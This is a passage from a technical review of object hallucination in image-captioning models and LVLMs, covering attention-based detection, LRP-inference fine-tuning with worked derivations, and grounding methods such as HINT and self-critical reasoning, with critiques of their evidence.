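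Word position may confound this result. If attention to the image falls over the course of a caption and invented objects become more frequent towards the end, low attention and invented objects will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Comparing correct and invented words at the same position would help control for this, but the study does not report such a comparison.

The study also measured the entropy of attention, which is low when attention concentrates on a few patches of the image and high when it spreads over many. In one caption, attention for the correct word "computer" concentrated on the computer, while attention for the invented "potted plant" spread across the image. Invented words had higher entropy on average (p < 0.01), but a difference in averages does not show that entropy can reliably identify individual invented words. The entropies of invented words formed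 two peaks, while those of correct words formed one. Two peaks would fit a mixture of words without visual support and words for misread objects, though nobody has checked whether the peaks correspond to these errors.

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, argue that the amount of attention is an unreliable signal. For layer l, they average the attention over heads and add it up over the image tokens:

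m⁽ˡ⁾ = Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The bat was not, but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58. Attention to the image stayed high in the early and middle layers, while "yes" was overtaking "no", and peaked in the layer that produced the wrong answer. A detector that looked for low attention would have missed this error.

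The example shows that a wrong answer can coincide with high image attention, but not how often. For a broader test, Cao and colleagues took questions that the model had answered wrongly in the hallucination subset of MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. They applied the model's output layer to each layer's hidden state to see which answer that layer favoured. The layer with the most image attention favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of cases. But the model's final answer was wrong in every case, so any layer close to the output would usually favour the wrong answer too. A direct test would compare image attention for right and wrong answers.

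Cao and colleagues propose to measure the texture of attention instead of its amount:

E⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/H) Σₕ ‖K ∗ A⁽ˡ,ʰ⁾‖

Here A⁽ˡ,ʰ⁾ is the attention of head h laid out as a map of the image, H is the number of heads, and K is a filter that compares each patch with its neighbours. The bars denote the square root of the summed squares, so E is high where attention changes abruptly from patch to patch. The layer with the lowest E favoured the right answer in 43% of the cases the model got wrong. Cao and colleagues interpret this as the correct answer appearing before later layers override it. But guessing would be right half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the 43% could also come from a layer where neither answer is clearly favoured yet.

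### True objects among the likely candidates

A captioner can name an absent object while still giving a high probability to objects that are present. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) examined this in detailed captions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open LVLM, wrote for 500 MSCOCO images. By the CHAIR object list, 176 captions named absent objects, at 190 points in total. At 63.2% of these points, the 50 most likely tokens included at least one object that was in the picture. The top 500 tokens, which are 0.33% of the 151,665-token vocabulary, included one at 95.8% of the points.

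Cho and Kim conclude that the model has the correct visual information even when it invents an object. The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because grammar already favours nouns at such points and the test accepts any true object. "Person" could rank highly after "next to a" in almost any photograph with people, without being the right word there. The image's contribution becomes clearer when Cho and Kim remove the picture and run the model again on the same caption. At each token, they recorded the highest score among objects that were present and the highest among absent ones, then averaged these scores:

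| Tokens | Present, with image | Absent, with image | Present, without image | Absent, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 88,706 tokens in the captions | 24.49 | 20.24 | 21.83 | 22.66 |
| 190 points at which the model named an absent object | 32.00 | 36.44 | 30.26 | 35.23 |

Cho and Kim call these values probabilities, but they look more like logits. If present objects had an average probability of 32% at the 190 points, they could hardly fall outside the top 50 in more than a third of cases. The gap between the scores for present and absent objects is what matters. Over all tokens, the image moved this gap by 5.08 in favour of present objects, enough to reverse the order. Where the model invented an object, the image moved the gap by only 0.53, and the absent object scored higher with or without the image.

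This is the best evidence here that language priors drive many invented objects in LVLM captions, since the earlier words were enough to rank the absent object first and the image barely counted against it. The contrast is probably exaggerated, though, because selecting the points where an absent object ranked first also selects those where the image helped least. A fairer baseline would be the points where the model correctly named an object. The average near zero may also hide opposite effects, with the image counting strongly against the invented word at some of the 190 points and in its favour at others.

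### Colour and material errors

Errors about attributes show most clearly how an image can push a model towards a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked three small open LVLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) whether an object had a certain colour, material or state. They considered only questions whose right answer was "no", so each "yes" was a false positive. To estimate the language prior, they replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes":

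δ_prior = z(yes | grey image) − z(no | grey image)

They then compared this prior with the false-positive rate for each attribute word, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.42 for 49 colour words, so the colours a model tended to affirm without a real picture were, to some extent, the ones it wrongly affirmed when shown one. For material words, the correlation was 0.03.

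On individual questions, the prior predicted errors poorly for every model. Its correlation with errors was 0.18 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.07 for each of the other two. A classifier that used only the prior was right 58.5% to 59.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 between errors and what they call the visual signal, and conclude that vision, not language, drives these mistakes. But this signal is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" with the real photograph. The model answers "yes" whenever that difference is positive, so the signal itself determines the errors it is correlated with. The signal also includes the language prior's contribution. Subtracting δ_prior would give a fairer estimate of the image's effect, as their derivation implies, but they do not report a correlation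 for that difference.

The individual material words are better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly said "yes" to 44.4% of the negative questions about rubber, 41.9% of those about paper and 26.0% of those about leather. With the grey image, the models did not lean towards "yes" for these words. Only the picture changed, so the photograph must have moved the answer from "no" to "yes". An attribution map for such an answer should show image support, so a detector that looks for missing support would accept the wrong answer.

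Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Qwen2.5-VL-3B seemed to have a false-positive rate of 45.5% for steel, but 18 of the 20 supposed errors involved objects that did look metallic. When Zhang and colleagues removed these, the rate fell to 4.5%. Tests of whether attribution maps separate right from wrong words also depend on such labels. If a correct word is labelled as wrong, a map that correctly shows strong image support for it counts as a failure.

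### Errors that a map can flag

Image support and correctness are separate properties, so there are four possible cases:

| | Strong image support | Little image support, or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Word is true of the image** | "dog" for a visible dog: the map rightly passes it | "snowboard" after "A man on a snowy slope is riding a": false alarm |
| **Word is false** | "banana" for a yellow frisbee: the map misses it | "fork" after "A plate of food with broccoli and a": the map flags it |

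Cho and Kim's results suggest that invented words like "fork", which an attribution map can flag, are common in at least one LVLM's captions. Because correct words such as "snowboard" can score just as low, rechecking a low-scoring word against the picture is safer than deleting it, which would reduce coverage.

Attribution's main weakness is that it misses errors where the model misread the image, such as the frisbee, Si and colleagues' toilet, and the rubber and paper errors. Neither a higher threshold nor a more accurate map would solve this, since even a perfectly accurate map would show that the model relied on the frisbee. The map can still help a person by showing that "banana" came from a round yellow object, but that person or another model has to recognise the object as a frisbee.

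The same limit affects correction. During retraining, a human caption can supply the right word, so the loss penalises "banana" however strongly the image supported it. When the model writes a new caption, it has no reference, and a method that only increases the image's influence could make "banana" even more likely.

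## Reweighting a captioner's features with relevance scores

Sun and colleagues developed LRP-inference fine-tuning, which uses attribution while retraining a captioner, with human captions supplying the correct words. For each word the trained captioner predicts, LRP identifies the features that supported or opposed it. The method strengthens the supporting features, weakens the opposing ones, and trains the captioner on the altered predictions. It needs no marked image regions and adds no parameters to the model. The work began as a workshop talk, Sun (2020), *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention*, and *Information Fusion* published the full paper by Sun and colleagues in 2022.

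### From relevance scores to a new prediction

In both of the captioners that Sun and colleagues studied, the last layer receives the sum of the context vector cₜ and the hidden state hₜ. Each vector has 512 elements if the image features come from a convolutional encoder and 1,024 if they come from an object detector. The method handles each training image as follows:

1. Run the captioner and take the most probable word, wₜ, at each position.
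2. If wₜ is a stop-word, such as "a" or "on", keep the original prediction.
3. Otherwise, use the epsilon rule of LRP to pass the word's score back through the last layer. Every element of cₜ and hₜ receives a relevance score.
4. Divide the scores of each vector by the largest absolute value in that vector, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Then add 1 to get weights between 0 and 2:

   ω_c = R(cₜ) ÷ max|R(cₜ)| + 1

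   ω_h = R(hₜ) ÷ max|R(hₜ)| + 1

5. Multiply each element by its weight (⊙) and run the last layer again:

   p̂ₜ = LastLayer(ω_c ⊙ cₜ + ω_h ⊙ hₜ)

6. Compare the original predictions p and the reweighted predictions p̂ with the human caption y, and update the model to reduce the mixed loss:

   L = λ · CE(p, y) + (1 − λ) · CE(p̂, y)

CE is the standard training loss, and λ was 0.5. Fine-tuning took one pass through the training data. The loss compares predictions with the human caption position by position, so the earlier words in step 1 presumably come from that caption, as in ordinary training.

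For captioners already optimised for CIDEr, the objective is different. Their training method, self-critical sequence training, samples a caption from the model's probabilities and compares it with the caption the model writes by always taking the most probable word:

reward = CIDEr(sampled caption) − CIDEr(most-probable-word caption)

Training makes sampled captions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. In LRP-inference fine-tuning, both captions come from p̂, and the original prediction p does not appear in the objective.

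Step 3 traces relevance back only to the inputs of the last layer. Sun and colleagues tested pixel maps by masking patches and scores for earlier words by deleting those words, but the method uses neither, so their tests provide little evidence about whether it should work. The method is also not specific to LRP, because in a single linear layer the epsilon rule gives almost the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient.

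Sun and colleagues do not say which prediction the captioner uses at test time. They describe the reweighted prediction, p̂, only as part of fine-tuning, which suggests that the captioner goes back to the original prediction, p, afterwards. In that case, any gain comes from the updated parameters, and captioning needs no extra computation. However, the models trained on the CIDEr reward would then generate captions from p, which their fine-tuning objective never used. If the captioner uses p̂ instead, every content word needs a second pass through the last layer, and some of the gain could come from the reweighting itself rather than from training.

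### The effect on the chosen word

The paper does not work out how the weights change a prediction, but the epsilon rule makes this easy to derive. Let rᵢ be the amount that element i adds to the logit z of the chosen word, and let M be the largest absolute value among these contributions. If ε is negligible, the relevance of element i equals rᵢ, so its weight is 1 + rᵢ/M. The new logit is

ẑ = z + Σᵢ rᵢ² ÷ M

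The squares are never negative, so the chosen word's logit always rises, by at least M. Positive contributions grow and negative ones shrink toward zero, and both changes raise the logit. With two input vectors, each adds its own sum of squares, divided by its own M, to the logit.

Reweighting also changes the logits of other words. If element i adds qᵢ to another word's logit, that logit changes by Σᵢ rᵢqᵢ ÷ M. Logits therefore rise for words that rely on the same features as the chosen word and fall for words that rely on the opposing features.

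The frisbee that a captioner called a banana shows the danger. Suppose the last layer had only three input features and, to keep the example simple, each stood for something recognisable. The numbers are invented:

| Feature | Contribution to "banana" | Weight | "banana" after reweighting | Contribution to "frisbee" | "frisbee" after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow colour | +2 | 2 | +4 | +0.5 | +1 |
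| held in a hand | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| round shape | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| logit | 2 | | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The round shape is the best evidence for "frisbee", but the method halves it because the shape counts against "banana". The lead of "banana" over "frisbee" grows from 0.5 to 3.5. If these were the only two words, the probability of "banana" would rise from 62% to 97%.

The chosen word's probability can fall even when its logit rises, because another word's logit may rise more if it depends more heavily on the same supporting features. With the same weights, the logit of a word with contributions of +4, −1 and −2 would rise from 1 to 5.5 and overtake that of "banana". In most cases, though, the reweighting should raise the probability of the word the captioner had already chosen, whether or not that word is right.

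Reweighting does not favour the image over the text either. In the earlier "fork" example, one image feature added 1 to the logit, another subtracted 2, and the earlier words added 5. The method normalises the two vectors separately, so the image features receive weights of 1.5 and 0, and the text receives a weight of 2. The image's total contribution changes from −1 to +1.5, so the image now appears to support the word instead of opposing it. The text's contribution doubles to 10, and the logit of "fork" rises from 4 to 11.5.

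Normalising the relevance scores of cₜ and hₜ separately also discards how much each vector contributed relative to the other, which is the most important comparison for detecting a language prior. The strongest element of each vector always receives a weight of 2 or 0, even if one vector contributed far more than the other. Sun and colleagues describe the method as separating the contributions of the image and the hidden state. The relevance scores do this, as far as cₜ and hₜ can stand for image and text, but the weights do not use the difference to shift the balance towards the image.

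### Correction through the reference caption

Any correction must therefore come from the human caption in the loss. If that caption says "frisbee", the reweighted prediction is now confidently wrong, and its loss is much higher (3.53 instead of 0.97 in the two-word example). The weights also determine which parts of the model change most. If training treats them as constants, which the paper does not specify, the gradient for the connection between feature i and a word is

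(p̂ − y) · ωᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature's value, p̂ is the reweighted probability of the word, and y is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others.

With λ = 0.5, when the human caption has "frisbee", the gradient for the connection between yellow and "banana" is about 2.1 times as large as in ordinary training, and the gradient for the round shape is about 0.9 times as large. When "banana" is correct, the gradient for yellow is about 0.6 times as large, because the reweighted prediction is already close to certain. The captioner thus learns more from its mistakes than from its correct words, and the largest changes affect the features that led to each mistake.

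This fits the motivation Sun and colleagues give, which is that someone who sees a green banana for the first time should revise their idea of a banana's colour but not of its shape. The same mechanism can weaken a language prior. If a captioner predicts "fork" where the human caption has another word, training reduces the influence of the text features that led to "fork".

However, the captioner uses the same connections for every picture. Weakening the link between "plate of food" and "fork" may also stop it from mentioning forks that are there, and correct uses of "fork" strengthen the link less than incorrect uses weaken it. The derivation therefore suggests that the captioner will use common words less often, which would improve precision but could reduce coverage.

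With the CIDEr reward, the correction is less direct because the score applies to the whole caption. An invented object lowers a sampled caption's score only as much as it reduces the caption's match with the references.

### Precision on common object words

Sun and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of two attention designs, two image encoders, two datasets and two ways of training. They gave each baseline one more epoch of standard training with the same settings, so the extra epoch alone cannot explain any difference. Precision again covers only the most common object words (20 in Flickr30K, 25 in MSCOCO). Each cell shows the baseline score followed by the score after LRP-inference fine-tuning.

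| Captioner | Flickr30K precision (%) | Flickr30K CIDEr | MSCOCO precision (%) | MSCOCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimised for CIDEr** | | | | |
| adaptive attention, convolutional encoder | 52.95 → 54.47 | 51.1 → 50.9 | 72.29 → 73.85 | 107.1 → 106.8 |
| adaptive attention, object detector | 63.84 → 64.61 | 63.8 → 61.9 | 78.57 → 80.55 | 111.6 → 111.1 |
| multi-head attention, convolutional encoder | 55.98 → 57.71 | 53.3 → 52.7 | 73.74 → 73.42 | 108.8 → 107.5 |
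| multi-head attention, object detector | 64.46 → 64.98 | 63.5 → 63.5 | 78.10 → 77.71 | 120.9 → 120.8 |
| **Trained only on the standard loss** | | | | |
| adaptive attention, convolutional encoder | 58.53 → 60.80 | 44.6 → 43.5 | 73.65 → 74.00 | 96.2 → 92.3 |
| adaptive attention, object detector | 60.70 → 65.01 | 53.3 → 52.2 | 79.06 → 79.80 | 107.4 → 103.0 |
| multi-head attention, convolutional encoder | 55.50 → 59.23 | 46.5 → 47.3 | 77.15 → 76.87 | 97.1 → 97.2 |
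| multi-head attention, object detector | 64.08 → 66.10 | 52.3 → 52.7 | 81.02 → 81.16 | 105.8 → 105.7 |

Precision rose in 13 of the 16 settings. It rose in all eight on Flickr30K, by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and in five of the eight on MSCOCO, where the average gain was 0.5 points. The three falls, each smaller than 0.4 points, were all in multi-head captioners.

Many of the individual gains are small enough to be chance. In the detection test on Flickr30K, the adaptive-attention captioner used the 20 words 1,742 times, which gives overall precision a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is up to about 1.7 points if their errors are independent. Only the two largest gains, 4.3 and 3.7 points, are clearly larger than this error would explain. The gains' consistent direction on Flickr30K makes a real effect more likely, but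 the eight settings are not independent tests because they share the same test images and words. Sun and colleagues report one result per setting and do not report how results vary between training runs.

They suggest two reasons for the weaker results on MSCOCO. The captioners may start with less bias because the dataset is larger and its vocabulary more balanced, and multi-head attention may already locate objects well. The first reason fits the table better, since multi-head captioners gained almost as much as adaptive ones on Flickr30K (2.0 points on average, compared with 2.2).

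On MSCOCO, replacing the convolutional encoder with the object detector raised the baselines' precision by 3.9 to 6.3 points, whereas LRP-inference fine-tuning raised precision by at most 2.0 points. The detector's features give the captioner candidate objects directly, so this comparison suggests that better image features can improve precision more than reweighting can.

On MSCOCO, all four baselines optimised for CIDEr had higher CIDEr scores but lower precision than their counterparts trained only on the standard loss. For the multi-head captioner with the object detector, CIDEr rose from 105.8 to 120.9, while precision fell from 81.02% to 78.10%. LRP-inference fine-tuning did not make up the lost precision, so leaving out the CIDEr stage would have avoided more errors on these words than the fine-tuning did. The comparison is less reliable for the convolutional encoders because they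 received additional tuning before the CIDEr stage.

Precision on a short list of words also doesn't measure whether the words that replace an invented object are correct. In one published example, the caption changed from a woman "in a blue shirt" "riding a bike" to a woman "in a blue tank top" "sitting on a bench". "Shirt" is on the Flickr30K list, but "tank top" and "bench" are on neither list, so the score would improve when "shirt" disappeared, even if the new words were wrong. Calling a tank top a shirt is also a much milder mistake than mentioning a fork that isn't there.

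Because the score does not measure coverage, the gains could come from better recognition or from using common words less often. Sun and colleagues reported no human ratings of the captions and no CHAIR scores, which would have shown whether invented objects declined across all the annotated MSCOCO categories.

### CIDEr and rare words

CIDEr fell in 12 of the 16 settings, stayed the same in one and rose in three. Most changes were small, and four other measures of similarity to the human captions moved by less than one point in every setting. The two large falls, from 107.4 to 103.0 and from 96.2 to 92.3, were for adaptive-attention captioners on MSCOCO trained with only the standard loss. Their precision rose by only 0.74 and 0.35 points. CIDEr is an imperfect measure of fluency, but these two results poorly support the claim that the method maintains sentence quality.

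To find out which images benefited, Sun and colleagues counted how often each word in the human captions occurred in the training data, ignoring stop-words. They took the count of the rarest word for each test image, then compared the averages for images whose CIDEr scores rose and images whose scores fell. In most settings, the images that improved had rarer words. The clearest case on MSCOCO was the adaptive-attention captioner with the object detector and the standard loss, where the average was 119.0 for images that improved and 150.6 for those that got worse.

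The difference was sometimes negligible (29.3 against 29.7 in one setting), and it was reversed for two captioners on Flickr30K, although the paper mentions only one exception. One of these two had the largest precision gain, from 60.70% to 65.01%. Its improved images had a higher average count than its degraded ones (31.7 against 28.1), so a captioner can gain precision without showing the pattern for rare words.

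Sun and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a trade-off in which the method helps where training data is sparse and slightly harms captions for which the model already had enough examples. They cite a similar result from an age-prediction model, where training with explanations helped a poorly represented age group and slightly hurt larger ones.

A simpler mechanism could also produce this pattern. If fine-tuning penalises wrong uses of common words more heavily, it shifts some probability to less common words. Captions would then improve when the human references contain rare words and get worse when common words were right. This would usefully correct frequency bias without requiring the captioner to use the image any better. The averages also don't show that captions improved overall for images with rare words in their references, since they only compare images whose captions improved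 with images whose captions got worse.

### Controls for the role of explanations

The baseline was also trained for an extra epoch, so longer training cannot explain the gains, but this comparison does not show that the relevance scores caused them. A random-map control would test this by shuffling the weights among the features before step 5 and repeating the training. If precision rose by the same amount, the relevance scores could not be the reason.

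Shuffling the weights would not be enough by itself, because LRP weights always raise the chosen word's logit, whereas shuffled weights would on average leave it almost unchanged. If the LRP version did better, the reason could be that it identifies the right features, or merely that it makes predictions more confident and so increases the loss on mistakes. A second control could multiply all the features by the same constant, chosen to make predictions as confident as the LRP version's. LRP-inference fine-tuning would need to outperform both controls to show that the choice of features matters. Sun and colleagues report neither test.

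They also did not test any transformer captioners. The multi-head version uses an attention design taken from transformers, but its decoder is still an LSTM with a separate context vector.

### CAPEV and later work

*Enhancing Caption Fidelity via Explanation-Guided Captioning with Vision-Language Fine-Tuning* (Müller, Patel and Rossi, 2025), a more recent preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents CAPEV, which also strengthens features that support a word and weakens those that oppose it. According to the abstract, CAPEV significantly reduces object hallucination on Flickr30K and MSCOCO while preserving fluency. This appears at first to provide independent support.

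It overlaps closely with the earlier work. Müller and colleagues use the same explanation methods and the same two captioner designs, under the same names. Their first 97 references match those of Sun and colleagues in order, but their list does not include the LRP-inference paper itself. Both papers also report identical sample sizes for the word-deletion test, with 3,710 object words and 11,686 stop-words for one captioner and 3,359 and 11,512 for the other. These numbers depend on the captions the trained models write, so separately trained models would be very unlikely to reproduce all four, especially since the preprint describes a different way of splitting text into tokens.

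The formula for reweighting is somewhat different:

c̃ₜ = cₜ ⊙ (1 + λ · tanh(R(cₜ)))

Tanh keeps each relevance score between −1 and 1, and λ here sets the strength of the adjustment. Unlike the earlier method, the formula changes only the context vector, not the hidden state, so it could in principle favour the image channel. Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards a fine-tuning method in their next section, but that section contains only experiments. They never give a training algorithm or a loss that uses the reweighted vector.

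None of the preprint's five tables reports object hallucination or object precision. They cover the effect of masking pixels, changes in captions after masking, human ratings of the heatmaps, similarity between models' maps and consistency across languages. In the first two, similar evidence counts in opposite ways, since one favours CAPEV when the model's confidence drops more after the most relevant pixels are masked, and the other favours it when caption scores drop less. The table of similarities also gives 0.726 in one direction and 0.702 in the other, although the formula should produce the same value for both.

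CAPEV therefore adds no independent evidence that reweighting reduces hallucination. The evidence still comes from the 16 settings that Sun and colleagues tested, and no other group appears to have published a replication. Sun and colleagues also suggested that the method could help captioners name objects absent from the training captions, but this remains untested.

No one appears to have applied LRP-inference fine-tuning to an LVLM either. It would take little extra compute, since it needs only one more pass through the last layer. But an LVLM's last layer receives a single vector that already mixes image and text information, so reweighting that vector would strengthen the token the model had predicted without separating the two sources. To favour image evidence, a method would have to trace relevance further back, to the image tokens, as AttnLRP does. It would also need a reference caption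 or another source of correct answers, because reweighting alone tends to reinforce the model's initial prediction.

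## Training explanations to match marked image regions

In LRP-inference fine-tuning, the human caption supplies the right word, but the training data does not specify which part of the picture should support it. Several older methods add that information using image regions that people marked as important. Most of these methods penalise the model when its attribution map favours other regions. Researchers developed them mainly for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture, so their results may not carry over to captions.

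### Covering the evidence

Marked regions can be useful even without an attribution map. Burns and colleagues, whose captioner often wrote "man" for a woman on a snowboard, added two losses to a captioner they called Equalizer. For the Appearance Confusion Loss, they covered the person with a mask. Wherever the human caption had a gendered word, they penalised the gap between the total probabilities of words for women and words for men:

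L = |Σ p(words for women | masked image) − Σ p(words for men | masked image)|

In the invented snowboarding example, the photograph with the snowboarder covered gave "man" a probability of 0.54 and "woman" 0.09, so the loss would be 0.45. The Confident Loss applies to the uncovered photograph and favours a clear choice of the correct gender. Together, the two losses push the captioner to base gendered words on the person instead of the snow or the board. Burns and colleagues report fewer gender errors than with earlier methods, and a ratio of women to men closer to that in the human captions.

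This approach requires sensible target probabilities for words when part of the image is masked. Equal probabilities for "man" and "woman" are reasonable when the mask covers a person, but it is less clear how probable "fork" should be when the mask covers a fork beside a plate of food.

### HINT's ranking loss

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, in *Taking a HINT* (2019), trained the attribution map itself. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), fine-tunes UpDn, a 2018 model that receives an image as one feature vector for each region an object detector proposes. The steps are:

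1. Score each region r using a human importance map. If E_in is the map's average value inside the region and E_out its average value outside, the score is s_r = E_in ÷ (E_in + E_out).
2. Calculate how sensitive the correct answer's score, o, is to the region's features, P_r, by summing the gradients: α_r = Σᵢ ∂o/∂P_rᵢ.
3. Find the set S of all pairs of regions that the human scores and the sensitivities put in opposite orders.
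4. Add up the gaps in sensitivity for these pairs, then add the ordinary task loss:

   L = Σ₍r′,r₎∈S |α_r′ − α_r| + λ · L_task

5. Update all the model's parameters. Since α is already a gradient, this step needs the gradient of a gradient.

The human maps came from VQA-HAT, a dataset whose annotators saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. The maps covered about 6% of the VQA data.

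Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a man eating a banana. When asked what he is eating, the model answers "hot dog", which is much more common in the training data. With invented scores for three regions, the comparison might look like this:

| Region | Human score | Sensitivity of "banana" | Sensitivity of "hot dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
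| banana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| man's face | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| wall | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HINT compares the human scores with the sensitivities of the correct answer, "banana". Two pairs of regions are in the wrong order. The banana and the face have a gap of 0.3, and the banana and the wall have a gap of 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.4. The loss would fall to zero if the sensitivity to the banana region rose above 0.5.

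However, the loss would also fall, from 0.4 to 0.04, if all three sensitivities shrank to a tenth of their size, and the model would then respond less to the image. The ranking loss only compares regions with each other, so it doesn't increase the image's influence relative to the text. Only the task loss discourages the model from ignoring the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQAv2, a standard VQA dataset, and on VQA-CPv2, which redistributes the same questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport …" questions in training and "volleyball" in the test. Wu and Mooney used the same two datasets for their own method, self-critical reasoning. The accuracies (%) were:

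| Model | VQA-CPv2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, as run for HINT | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| UpDn with HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |
| UpDn, as cited by Wu and Mooney | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| UpDn with self-critical reasoning | 49.45 | 72.36 | 10.93 | 48.02 | 62.2 |

HINT improved overall accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 7.2 points. Most of this gain came from yes/no questions, which improved by 22 points. Questions with other answers, such as objects and colours, are more like captioning, but they improved by only 2.9 points.

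Applying the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients did not help (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers may not use what the attention module selects. When they masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer correlated much better with gradients (0.48) than with attention (0.10).

### HINT on captions

For captioning, Selvaraju and colleagues used object outlines from MSCOCO instead of human attention maps. They linked 830 words in the human captions to the dataset's 80 object categories, linking both "child" and "woman" to the person category, for example. The ranking loss applied only when the correct next word was one of the 830. To match the VQA experiment, they used 6% of the outlines.

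The effect on the captions was small. On a "robust" split of MSCOCO, whose training and test images contain different combinations of objects, CIDEr rose from 90 to 92. On the standard split, it fell from 106 to 104. Selvaraju and colleagues report no CHAIR scores or other measure of invented objects.

The maps changed more clearly. On the robust test images, the rank correlation between the captioner's sensitivities and the object outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, which is still low. In a study, 42 crowdworkers found the HINT captioner's maps more reasonable in 49.9% of responses and the original captioner's in 33.1%. But the maps explained words from the human caption, not words the captioners had written, so the study doesn't show that the captions were more accurate.

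The training also doesn't directly address invented objects. A fork that isn't in the image has no outline, and the word "fork" doesn't appear in the human caption, so the ranking loss never acts on it. HINT can strengthen the link between "dog" and a visible dog, but it weakens the link between "plate of food" and "fork" only indirectly.

### Self-critical reasoning

Wu and Mooney addressed this gap for VQA by also penalising wrong answers. Their method proceeds as follows, with S(a, v) as the sensitivity of answer a to region v, and a* as the correct answer:

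1. Choose a set I of regions that probably includes the most important one. The set can come from human attention maps, from written explanations of the answer, or simply from the nouns in the question and answer.
2. For each region in I, add up how much the regions outside I exceed it in sensitivity for the correct answer. The smallest total is the influence-strengthening loss:

   L_infl = minᵢ∈I Σⱼ∉I max(S(a*, vⱼ) − S(a*, vᵢ), 0)

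3. Call the region with the smallest total v*.
4. Take up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one, and penalise their sensitivity to v*:

   L_crit = Σ_a w(a) · [S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*)]

5. Add both losses, with their own weights, to the task loss.

The weight w(a) is small when the wrong answer means almost the same as the right one, as with "cow" and "cattle". In the banana example, if I contains only the banana region, L_infl is 0.4. If w("hot dog") is 0.5, L_crit is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. This loss pushes the model to stop treating the banana as evidence for "hot dog".

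The result depends on the choice of I. If I also contained the man's face, the face would become v*, because "banana" is already more sensitive to the face than to the wall. L_infl would then be zero, and neither loss would correct the use of the banana region. Wu and Mooney put six objects in each set, so such cases could be common.

Self-critical reasoning with written explanations reached 49.45% on VQA-CPv2 (see table), and most of the gain again came from yes/no questions. Using object sets built from nouns in the question and answer gave 48.47%, although these sets contained only a little over half of the objects in the human-derived sets. The small difference in accuracy was an early sign that the exact regions might not matter much.

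Wu and Mooney also measured how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v* than the correct answer was. This rate fell from 35.5% to 19.6% of all questions, partly because the model gave fewer wrong answers. It also fell as a share of wrong answers, from roughly 59% to 39%, so the loss did change the sensitivities it targeted.

### The random-map control

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the marked regions caused the gains. They fine-tuned UpDn with HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR) using four kinds of region scores:

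- **Human:** the original scores.
- **Inverted:** one minus the human score, so that the least relevant regions ranked highest.
- **Fixed random:** scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, then kept the same throughout training.
- **Changing random:** new random scores in every epoch.

The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, training data | VQAv2, validation data |
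|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
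| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| no maps, zero-answer loss on a fixed 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the choice of regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while every version beat the baseline by about eight or nine points. Within each method, the versions did not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.3). Pairs of versions were both right or both wrong on about 89% to 97% of questions, compared with 81% to 86% when a version was paired with the baseline.

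Random scores that keep changing put any pair of regions in the wrong order half the time, so the expected ranking loss under HINT's formula is half the sum of all the gaps between the regions' sensitivities. The model can lower this loss only by making its sensitivities more alike. This training discourages reliance on any particular region, yet test accuracy still rose by eight points.

Shrestha and colleagues then removed the maps altogether. Their zero-answer loss adds a second term, which treats every possible answer as wrong:

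L = BCE(P, correct answers) + BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the task loss for UpDn, and P contains a score between 0 and 1 for each answer. The gradient of the added term with respect to an answer's logit equals the answer's score, so the term most strongly lowers the logits of answers the model already favours, including those favoured by the language prior. Applying the term to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

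### Why forgetting the prior helps on VQA-CPv2

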